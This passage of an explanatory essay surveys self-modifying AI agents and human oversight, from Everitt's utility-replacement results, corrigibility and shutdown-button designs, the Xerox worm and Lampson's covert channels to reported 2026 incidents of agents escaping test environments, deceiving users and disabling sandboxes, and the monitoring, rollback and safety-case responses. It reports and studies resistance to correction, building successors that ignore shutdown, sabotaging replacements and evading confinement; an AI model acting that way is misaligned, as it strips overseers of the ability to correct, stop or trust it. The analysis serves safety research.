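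At every step, the agent in the model acts on the world and chooses the utility function it will use at the next step, which can be any function. Real agents have less freedom than this, but if an agent with this much freedom does itself no harm, neither will one with less.

Suppose a chess program has ten games left to play. Its utility function gives one point per win, and it expects to win six. Through a bug in the interface, it can replace this function with one that gives a full point for every game, whatever the result. (Everitt and colleagues use a similar bug as an example.) After that, no move would be better than any other, and the program would win perhaps one game by luck. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, which rate this choice differently:

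| Agent | How it rates the future | Keep the goal | Replace it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | by the utility function it will have then | 6 | 10 | replace |
| Ignorant | by the present function, assuming that its play won't change | 6 | 6 | either |
| Realistic | by the present function, allowing for the change in its play | 6 | 1 | keep |

Everitt and colleagues prove that the hedonistic agent can do no better than switch to a utility function that gives everything the maximum score. In the worst case, the agent then acts only to keep existing and receiving that score, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent has no reason either to modify itself or to avoid doing so, so it may adopt a harmful version by accident. If the first version of a realistic agent always chooses the best act, every later version will choose acts that are just as good by the original utility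 function.

Omohundro's conclusion requires the agent to foresee what a changed version of itself would do and to judge that future by its present goal. The model also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will change it, and that a change does not directly affect the world or the utility. An agent that relies on proofs has difficulty foreseeing a successor's choices because of the Löbian obstacle.

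Everitt and colleagues consider it an advantage that the designer doesn't have to penalise self-modification. A penalty would also block useful changes, such as faster code with the same behaviour, and a penalty that exempts only useful changes would be hard to write.

The theorem covers the utility function but not the information that goes into it. If the chess program's function counts reported wins, a realistic agent will keep that function but may still alter the software that reports the wins. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine did something similar when it removed the markers its checker relied on.

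### Offers that cost the agent its abilities

An agent can also keep its goal and lose the ability to pursue it. Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, studied this with an offer they call the Simpleton Gambit. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent is offered a larger reward than it could get any other way if it makes itself unable to act from then on. An agent that maximises utility accepts. If the chess program could get twenty points for never moving again, then under the realistic calculation accepting would be worth 20 and refusing 6. If the offer were false, the program would have given up its six wins for nothing. Everitt's theorem doesn't apply because the reward depends directly on the modification.

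In a companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, and let the agent alter its own inputs. They compared agents that seek reward, a fixed goal, correct predictions or new knowledge. Under reasonable circumstances, the reward-seeking agent behaved exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its code intact. Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved entirely as expected. These results are a problem for designers, who usually want a program to do something other than learn and may need to change its code.

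### Small errors of choice

A perfectly rational agent has little use for self-modification because it already chooses the best act, but real programs rewrite themselves because they are imperfect. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) therefore examines what happens to Everitt's result when the agent makes small mistakes.

Their agent gets between 0 and 1 point of utility at each step and discounts the future by a factor γ. If γ is 0.9, a point at the next step counts as 0.9 now, a point at the step after that as 0.81, and so on, so a perfect future is worth 10 points. The agent's choice at the start may fall short of the best one by up to ε points. Let δ be the number of points that the version in charge at step t will lose, counted from that step. Then:

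```
loss as counted at step 1:      γ^(t-1) × δ
the first choice allows only:   γ^(t-1) × δ  ≤  ε
so at step t:                   δ  ≤  ε / γ^(t-1)
```

The loss also can't exceed the value of a perfect future. With an ε of 0.1, or 1% of that value, the limit grows like this:

| Step | 1 | 11 | 21 | 31 | 41 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible loss, out of 10 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 10 |

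An agent can come close to this limit by choosing perfectly for 44 steps and then handing over to a version that does everything wrong. Counted from step 1, the loss is only 0.9<sup>44</sup> × 10, or 0.097 points, which is within the permitted error. Tětek and colleagues call this exponential deterioration, but only the loss as counted from each later step grows exponentially. The agent's behaviour is perfect until it collapses, so tests during the first 44 steps would reveal no problem. For a more patient agent, with γ at 0.99 and a permitted error that is again 1% of a perfect future, the limit reaches a total loss later, at step 460.

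Other imperfections don't build up in this way. Suppose the agent always chooses the act it judges best, but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step. It can lose at most 0.2 points out of 10, whether at step 1 or step 1,000. An agent with slightly wrong beliefs about the world can lose more, up to 1.65 points if its predictions are off by 0.01, but this limit doesn't grow either. Nor does the limit for an agent that discounts the future too heavily. In all three cases, the agent judges each rewrite by the same slightly wrong standard and finds no reason to adopt a worse one.

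These are worst-case results, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will do so badly. They assume that the agent can make any modification at any time, that modifications have no direct effect on its surroundings or utility, and that nobody can correct it. They also set a fixed upper limit on its errors, whereas a more realistic model might make large errors possible but rare. The agent doesn't reason explicitly about its own fallibility, but they doubt that doing so would help in their model, because that reasoning would be just as fallible.

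They contrast this with an agent that can't modify itself, whose loss stays within ε at every step. The contrast depends on an assumption, since a fixed program could also be written to act well for 44 steps and badly afterwards. The difference comes from when the standard is applied. If every new version had to come within 0.1 points of the best possible future, counted from its own first step, the loss could never exceed 0.1. A gate that judges successors only by their effect on the first version's discounted total doesn't guarantee that limit.

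### A kept goal can be the wrong goal

Even a realistic agent that never makes a mistake preserves only the utility function it started with. Suppose the chess designer wanted beginners to enjoy their games, but wrote "one point per win" because wins are easy to count. After complaints, she decides to replace the function. With the new function, the program would win two of its next ten games instead of six. Under its current function, accepting the correction is worth 2 points and avoiding it is worth 6, so the program would avoid the correction for the same reason it would prevent a bug in the interface from changing its goal.

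Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem and two related ones. A realistic agent whose utility function is designed to change as it learns what people want has reason to modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove a rule that makes it try unfamiliar actions, because such experiments usually lower expected utility. Without them, however, it may never discover that its beliefs about the world are wrong.

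*Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares, Stuart Armstrong and two colleagues, named the property missing here. A corrigible agent at least tolerates its designers' attempts to correct it or shut it down, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, and repairs broken safety measures or reports them. It also preserves the designers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other agents. Without this last requirement, an agent could let its designers switch it off but leave its work to a successor that wouldn't let them do the same.

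Soares and his colleagues looked for a utility function that would achieve this in a small case, an agent with a shutdown button. The obvious attempt gives the agent one score for normal work and another for shutting down after the button is pressed. If normal work is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 1, the agent has reason to keep people away from the button, but if shutting down is worth 15, it has reason to press the button itself. Armstrong had earlier proposed adding a top-up to the shutdown score, calculated separately for each act, so that the agent scores the same whether or not the button is pressed. The agent then has no reason to cause or prevent a press.

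But this also removes any reason to build successors that obey the button. Suppose that wiring the button into a successor costs 0.1 points of normal work:

| Successor | Nobody presses | Somebody presses, before the top-up | Top-up | Somebody presses, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 9.9 | 1 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Ignores the button | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The top-up to the agent's score makes up for everything lost when a successor ignores the button, so the agent builds a successor that ignores it to save a tenth of a point. One version of the method had another fault, because it based the top-up on how well things go when nobody presses the button. The agent could therefore raise its score by arranging for a press whenever things went badly. Soares and his colleagues concluded that none of their proposals met all the requirements.

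A designer could penalize a program for building successors that ignore the shutdown button, but she would first have to define what counts as a successor. Her definition would have to cover cases like Omohundro's, in which a program creates a separate agent to do the calculations it is forbidden to do itself.

### An agent with reason not to improve itself

Omohundro expected a system to improve itself and keep its goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that a system may be unable to do both, and that its present goal would then give it a reason not to improve itself. He starts from the usual argument that people have reason to be wary of AI systems more capable than themselves, because nobody knows how to give such systems the right goals. He argues that an AI building a more capable successor would have the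 same reason to be wary.

A program that copies its reward into a successor may still create one that works against its goal. Salib gives the example of a program that a company trains to make paper clips. If the training rewarded the program only for the clips it made itself, a successor with an exact copy of that reward would compete with it for metal. Even if the two shared a single reward, their goals could differ, because training may produce a goal that only resembles the reward. The first program may have learned to value bending metal into clips, while the successor finds that casting them is faster and learns to value that, which wastes metal by the first program's standard.

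Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests with keys. In training there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers later supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent collected every key before opening the last chest.

Everitt's result is weaker for language models and other trained systems. In Everitt's model, an agent chooses its next utility function directly, but a trained system's goals, if it has any, are spread across billions of weights, and neither the system nor its designers can read them off and copy them.

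Salib then asks in what order an AI would acquire three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger in doing so, and giving an improved version the right goals. He thinks recognising the danger is the easiest, since most people can follow the argument, and getting the goals right is the hardest. If so, an AI of roughly human ability would see the danger before it could remove it. Salib predicts that progress would level off at that level for a time, "at least if AIs have their way". If getting the goals right turned out to be easier than he thinks, people could probably do it too.

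The weak point in Salib's argument is the assumption that a program that recognises a danger will decline the risk. Suppose the chess program is certain to win six games as it is, but could build a successor that would win nine if it shared the program's goal and none if it didn't. Building the successor would win more games on average if the chance of a shared goal is above two thirds. Salib's argument works only if that chance is low, or if the loss would be much worse than a few games.

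His argument also covers only systems that decide for themselves whether to improve, and he excludes tools that people direct. The self-modifying agents that researchers have built so far rewrote their code because the designers' outer loop prompted them to. AlphaEvolve has helped speed up the training of the Gemini models that propose its changes, without anyone asking whether this served a goal of AlphaEvolve's own.

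Even if Salib is right, designers could still lose control of their programs. He suggests that a few such AIs could agree among themselves not to improve, perhaps by showing one another their code, and could stop people from building better ones by spoiling data or adding bugs. He presents this as a way to prevent a disaster that people can't agree to prevent, but a designer whose program secretly damages its replacement has lost control of both programs.

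### Goals that change at a limited pace

Omohundro and Salib both assume that a changed goal is a loss. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on general-purpose AI for decades, disputes this in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024). He argues that human goals are ambiguous and keep changing, so an exact copy of them at one moment is unlikely to be coherent. He also doubts that fixed parts or guardrails would hold in a human-level system, because its flexible parts would find ways around the fixed ones, or it could persuade or bribe somebody to change them.

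Goertzel instead proposes metagoals, which are goals about how a system's other goals may change. Some are meant to make the other goals settle until they stop changing. Others allow what he calls moderated goal evolution, in which goals may keep changing but never abruptly. In the more flexible versions, the metagoal can also change gradually, and so can the measure of what counts as gradual. He suggests combining the two kinds, so that a system lets its goals develop when this seems safe and holds them steady when too much is uncertain.

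Letting goals change gradually addresses a real weakness of fixed goals, since the chess designer's mistake would not have to last forever. But limiting how fast goals change doesn't limit how much they change in total, because small changes can add up over generations, as small losses do when a gate compares each version only with the one before it. A system that can also revise its measure of "gradual" might classify a fast change as gradual.

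Goertzel relies mainly on the contraction mapping theorem for the case where goals settle. The theorem covers any rule that always brings two different starting points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Repeating such a rule leads to a single point, wherever it starts. One such rule is "halve the number and add 3". Starting from 100, it gives 53, 29.5, then 17.75. Starting from 0, it gives 3, 4.5, then 5.25. Both sequences approach 6.

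Goertzel applies the theorem to probabilities for the whole state of an AI system, and says that his proofs are only sketches. He expects this approach to produce a strong bias towards what the system's creators intended, not an absolute guarantee. But the theorem alone gives no advantage to the goals a system starts with, because the resting point depends entirely on the rule, as the example shows. A designer who used this method would therefore have to put her intention into the rule for revising goals.

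## Isolation, limits and human approval

A designer can restrict what a successor is able to do even without knowing what goals it will end up with. A program on a computer with no network connection can't send anything to another computer, whatever its goals are. The methods in this table help a designer predict, check or correct what a successor does, but none of them ensures that it does what the designer intends, because it can do the wrong thing while staying within every limit.

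| Method | How it works | What the designer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The successor runs where it can't reach other machines or files | Prediction of what it can't affect |
| Limits on time and copies | The successor stops after a set time, or can't exceed a set number of copies | Prediction of how far it can spread, and some correction, because it ends without anybody's help |
| Protected outer loop | Successors can't change the code that tests, stores and stops them | Checking and correction that no successor can switch off |
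| Recorded lineage | The system stores what each successor came from and what it did | Checking after the event, and a way to find everything that needs correction |
| Rollback | The designer returns to a stored earlier version | Correction of the program, but not of what it has already done |
| Staged release | A few people use the successor before many do | Checking under real conditions, and correction while the harm is small |
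| Human sign-off | The successor takes effect only after somebody approves it | Checking, as far as that person understands the evidence, and a veto |

### The Xerox worm

Around 1980, two researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center lost control of a program that copied itself. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, describe how it used the centre's computers, more than 100 machines on one network, many of which stood idle at night. A worm was a program spread over several machines, with a copy, called a segment, on each. Every segment knew how many machines the worm should occupy. If one disappeared, the others replaced it:

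1. A segment asks one machine after another whether it is idle.
2. An idle machine answers yes.
3. The segment asks that machine to restart and load its next program from the segment.
4. The segment sends a copy of the program it is running.
5. The new copy sets itself up for its own machine and joins the worm.

The researchers used worms to show a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, to test the network and to run an alarm clock that telephoned people. To reassure the machines' owners, they left out the code for accessing disks, so no worm could damage anybody's files. They could therefore rule out that harm without knowing what else a worm would do.

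Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines one night, and by morning dozens of machines had crashed. When somebody restarted a machine, the worm loaded its program into it and the machine crashed again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy of the program had been corrupted while moving between machines, so that new segments crashed while setting themselves up. The worm therefore never reached its full size and kept searching for more machines. The surviving segments could have been anywhere in a large building, and some of the rooms were locked.

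The two had worried vaguely about something like this, so they had built in an emergency stop. A separate program sent every segment a stop command over the network, and the worm stopped. People then had to restart about 100 crashed machines by hand, because a crashed machine could not be restarted over the network. The stop depended on code inside the worm, so it would have failed if the corruption had damaged that code too.

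A worm could also outgrow its limit without any corruption. Suppose a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable, and someone temporarily disconnects the cable in the middle. Each segment loses contact with the other and starts a replacement. When the cable is reconnected, there are four segments instead of two, although each one followed its rules. Shoch and Hupp therefore wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network, kept a log, and could shrink or stop any worm that grew too large.

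To test the replacement procedure, the researchers also gave each segment of one worm a timer that made it expire after a short, random interval. The worm kept running because the remaining segments replaced each one that expired. A time limit on each copy is therefore not enough to end a process like this, and the designer has to limit the whole line of successors. After the early trials, the worms ran without faults until the researchers stopped them, and one ran for over a month.

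### Lampson's confinement problem

Shoch and Hupp wanted their program to travel, but Butler Lampson, at the same research centre, had earlier asked how to keep a program from passing on data. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes a customer who lets someone else's program work on his private data. The program can harm him by giving wrong results or by leaking the data to the program's owner. Unlike wrong results, a leak usually leaves no evidence. The confinement problem is how to make leaks impossible for any program, whatever it contains.

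Forbidding the program to call on any other program would be enough, but Lampson considered this "quite impractical", since even innocent requests to the operating system can carry information. If the bill sent to the program's owner can be for any of 1,024 amounts, the choice of amount can convey ten bits of the customer's data. A program can also send a message by computing heavily and then pausing, if another program on the same computer detects the changes in speed. Lampson called paths like this last one covert channels, because nobody intended them to carry information. The customer can stop leaks through the bill by fixing its amount in advance. Against covert channels, he can have the system even out the program's speed, or accept a slow leak because that costs less. Lampson doubted that anybody could rigorously list every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

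One of his rules is that if a confined program calls a program the customer doesn't trust, the second program must be confined too. A successor that writes another program inside its sandbox must therefore pass on its restrictions, and the surrounding system must enforce this. In the Self-Taught Optimizer experiments, a small share of the rewritten programs turned off the sandbox through a setting in the editable code.

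Isolation also has to end if the successor is to be useful. A designer can test a new version of the parcel program on a sealed computer for a month, but then she has to install it at the counters. If the sealed program's task is to write code, its legitimate output is a program that will run somewhere else. Isolation protects the world during the test, but the decision to release the program or its output needs another kind of check.

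### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, AI agents broke out of an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint from the *New York Times*, reports about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems breached or tried to breach outside organisations, or did other things that nobody had told them to do. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems without the developers' knowledge.

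Months before the July attack, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. By their account, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to keep the release on schedule. A spokesman told the newspaper that OpenAI takes such concerns seriously but needs to move faster on security.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reports that the company put stronger barriers around any code that a model writes and redesigned its networks so that one breach would not by itself give access to the internet. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks) on the latest models it meant to release.

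OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which until then had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. Simple detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. The most serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitors.

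These measures didn't end the escapes. On 20 September a model in training got limited internet access through a mistake in the network settings, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. This account comes from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on a policy document that OpenAI published in November. In that document, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI concludes that developers should train their most advanced models without live internet access, and that isolation alone can't contain highly capable models. OpenAI now has its strongest models attack its own barriers continuously, to find gaps before a model in training does. These tests show whether the barriers hold against existing models, but they are weaker evidence of whether the barriers would hold against a more capable successor.

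OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that, according to IT之家, can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. Unlike the Xerox worm's emergency stop, it is part of the system that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on a shutdown routine in each research project.

Stopping an agent now takes much less time than deciding to stop it. Under the August targets, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both steps took the full time, an agent could continue for an hour before anybody gave the order to stop it, which takes 35 seconds to carry out. Wiener's objection to the off switch was about this kind of delay, which lasted six months in his example of a bottle factory.

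### Staged release, rollback and records

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company found new faults by letting a few employees use a model before anyone else. The model, which could work on a task for a long time, failed in ways that none of the tests before release had revealed, so the company withdrew it. The developers turned the observed failures into new tests, trained the model further and began monitoring whole sequences of actions instead of single steps. They then restored limited access. OpenAI reports that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. A small group of users can still miss a fault that appears once in a million tasks.

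In September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the new model deceived users about its actions more than its predecessor did in tests, and more often went beyond what they had authorised. OpenAI kept the base model and hoped to train later versions from it. Cancelling the model removes the fault only if it arose in the discarded training, and not in the base model or in a method that OpenAI will use again.

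Rollback is harder when a faulty model has helped to produce others. Suppose model A grades the answers used to train model B and writes training examples for model C, which later writes examples for model D. If the company finds that A is deceptive, deleting A is not enough, because B and C learned from it directly and D learned from C. Without a record of which models helped to train which others, the company could easily miss D.

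OpenAI proposed such records in September 2026. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, developers should be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as grading or writing training data, so that they can remove its influence. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should store logs of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. The Darwin Gödel Machine also kept its archive out of its agents' reach, and its researchers could use the archive to trace the missing markers. But a model has no list of accepted changes that a designer can edit, so to remove A's influence from D, the company would probably have to return to a version of D that had not yet been trained on C's examples and repeat the training without them.

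### Code that models write and people approve

Human approval matters most where models help to build their own successors. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. The company also says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is still much weaker at choosing research goals.

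In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. The number of lines is a better measure of how much code there is to review, and the company reports that human review has become "a new bottleneck".

The pressure on reviewers follows from Amdahl's law, which says that when only part of a process becomes faster, the remaining part limits the overall speedup. If a change takes four hours to write and one hour to review, a model that wrote the code instantly would cut the total from five hours to one, so the work could go at most five times as fast. Any further gain has to come from reviewing faster, reviewing less, or letting a program do the reviewing.

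A 2006 study of 2,500 code reviews at Cisco, by a company that sells reviewing software, found that reviewers who read more than about 450 lines an hour usually found fewer defects per line than average. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer needs 15 minutes a day to check the work of a colleague who adds 100 lines, and two hours if the colleague adds 800. A company can choose to spend that time, but it then loses part of the speed it wanted from the model.

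Anthropic has Claude review every proposed code change before it is merged. The company tested this reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that it would have caught roughly a third of them. Good engineers had made these mistakes, and the checks of the time had missed them, so catching a third is a real improvement. But Anthropic doesn't report how often the reviewer raises false alarms, or whether it does as well on code that Claude wrote, where author and reviewer may miss the same mistakes.

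The growing volume of code could also outweigh the gain from review. Suppose a company has nine such incidents a year, and its codebase starts to grow eight times as fast. At the same rate of faults per line, it would have 72 incidents a year. A reviewer that caught a third of them would leave 48.

Some of the other evidence for the quality of Claude's work also depends on Claude's own judgment. In May 2026, another copy of Claude judged that it had succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks employees gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. Many employees, though not all, think its code is now about as good as human code. None of these figures measures how well people review what Claude writes. Programmers failed to notice that GenProg's patches were wrong, so reviewers may also miss errors in Claude's code.

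### Setting the direction

Anthropic responds to the worry about losing control by saying that people still choose the goals and judge the results. In one of its research projects, for example, agents built on Claude looked for ways to have a weaker model supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, with 800 hours of combined work and $18,000 of computing.

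People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so they supplied the specification and the proxy, as a designer does in genetic programming. The agents designed every experiment, and Anthropic describes setting the direction as the only meaningful human role in the project. The high-scoring method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and finding this out required testing it on them.

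Models may also come to make more of the decisions about the direction of research. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had chosen a poor next step, showed models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred the step proposed by the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases, and the step proposed by the best model of April 2026 in 64%. This sample favoured the models because it included only poor human choices. On 127 other moments, when the human choice was good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Human judgement was therefore still valuable in this test, but someone would have to know when to rely on it.

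Setting priorities also does little to check the work. The designer of the parcel program set its priorities well but still released a program that charged £12 instead of £9. Anthropic describes one possible future in which the rare misalignment in today's models grows more frequent and less understood as they build their successors, until people lose control. In another, the models are good enough to solve the problem themselves or wise enough to halt. Anthropic adds that people may be unable to build the tools that would show which is happening.

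Although the figures don't show which of these futures will happen, they show that the check on each new model depends partly on earlier models, so a fault in Claude could affect both its successor's code and the review of that code. If it did, adding more reviewers of the same kind would help little because they would tend to miss the same errors, as three test suites based on one wrong price table would.

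### Safety cases for training runs

The other task developers keep for people is approving releases. A person can refuse a successor without reading all of its code, as the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows. But approval at release comes late for a model that helps build its successor, because employees use the model inside the company first. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) made AI self-improvement one of three abilities the company tracks for severe risks. A model that reaches the framework's "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, but it needs them during development only if it reaches the higher "Critical" level.

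In September 2026 OpenAI proposed making the decision earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The nuclear power and aviation industries already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

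The procedure, as 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes it for a Chinese financial news site, has several steps:

1. The training team writes the safety case, which covers how it trains the model to behave, how it isolates it and how it monitors it.
2. A member of another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk.
3. The training team responds.
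4. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
5. If an urgent alert during the run goes unanswered for too long, the run pauses automatically.
6. If somebody discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security hole, a plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect.

Letting any one reviewer veto a run makes this gate stricter than a majority vote. If each of three reviewers independently has a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one will spot it 87.5% of the time, while a majority will spot it only 50% of the time. The reviewers aren't independent, though, because they read the same document and work for the same company, which loses time and money if they refuse. The dissent report and the rule that leaders' performance reviews include safety are meant to counter this. According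 to 卜, OpenAI was still putting the recommendations into effect, and The Indian Express notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. No one has yet published how many runs the reviewers have stopped or how many faults they have missed.

The automatic pause is a good use of human approval, because a reviewer who can't keep up then slows the process instead of letting everything through. A safety case also reduces the reading to an amount people can manage. But its evidence comes largely from automated investigators, models that attack the barriers, and agents that look for faults in the training tasks. The senior leaders can question this evidence but can't repeat all the work behind it.

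Outsiders could examine a successor program, and they would have less to lose from a delay than its developer. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by *Hindustan Times*, reports that Anthropic agreed in autumn 2026 to give staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, nearly the same access as its own employees, except on some subjects, including the design of its models. OpenAI ran a trial with researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

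InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it went far beyond what people can understand. Companies could raise the limit as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. This is close to Wiener's demand that human understanding grow as fast as the machines' performance.

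The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limit. The limit would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, along with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture the gains models make by reasoning in steps. A successor could therefore become much more capable without approaching a limit based on perplexity alone.
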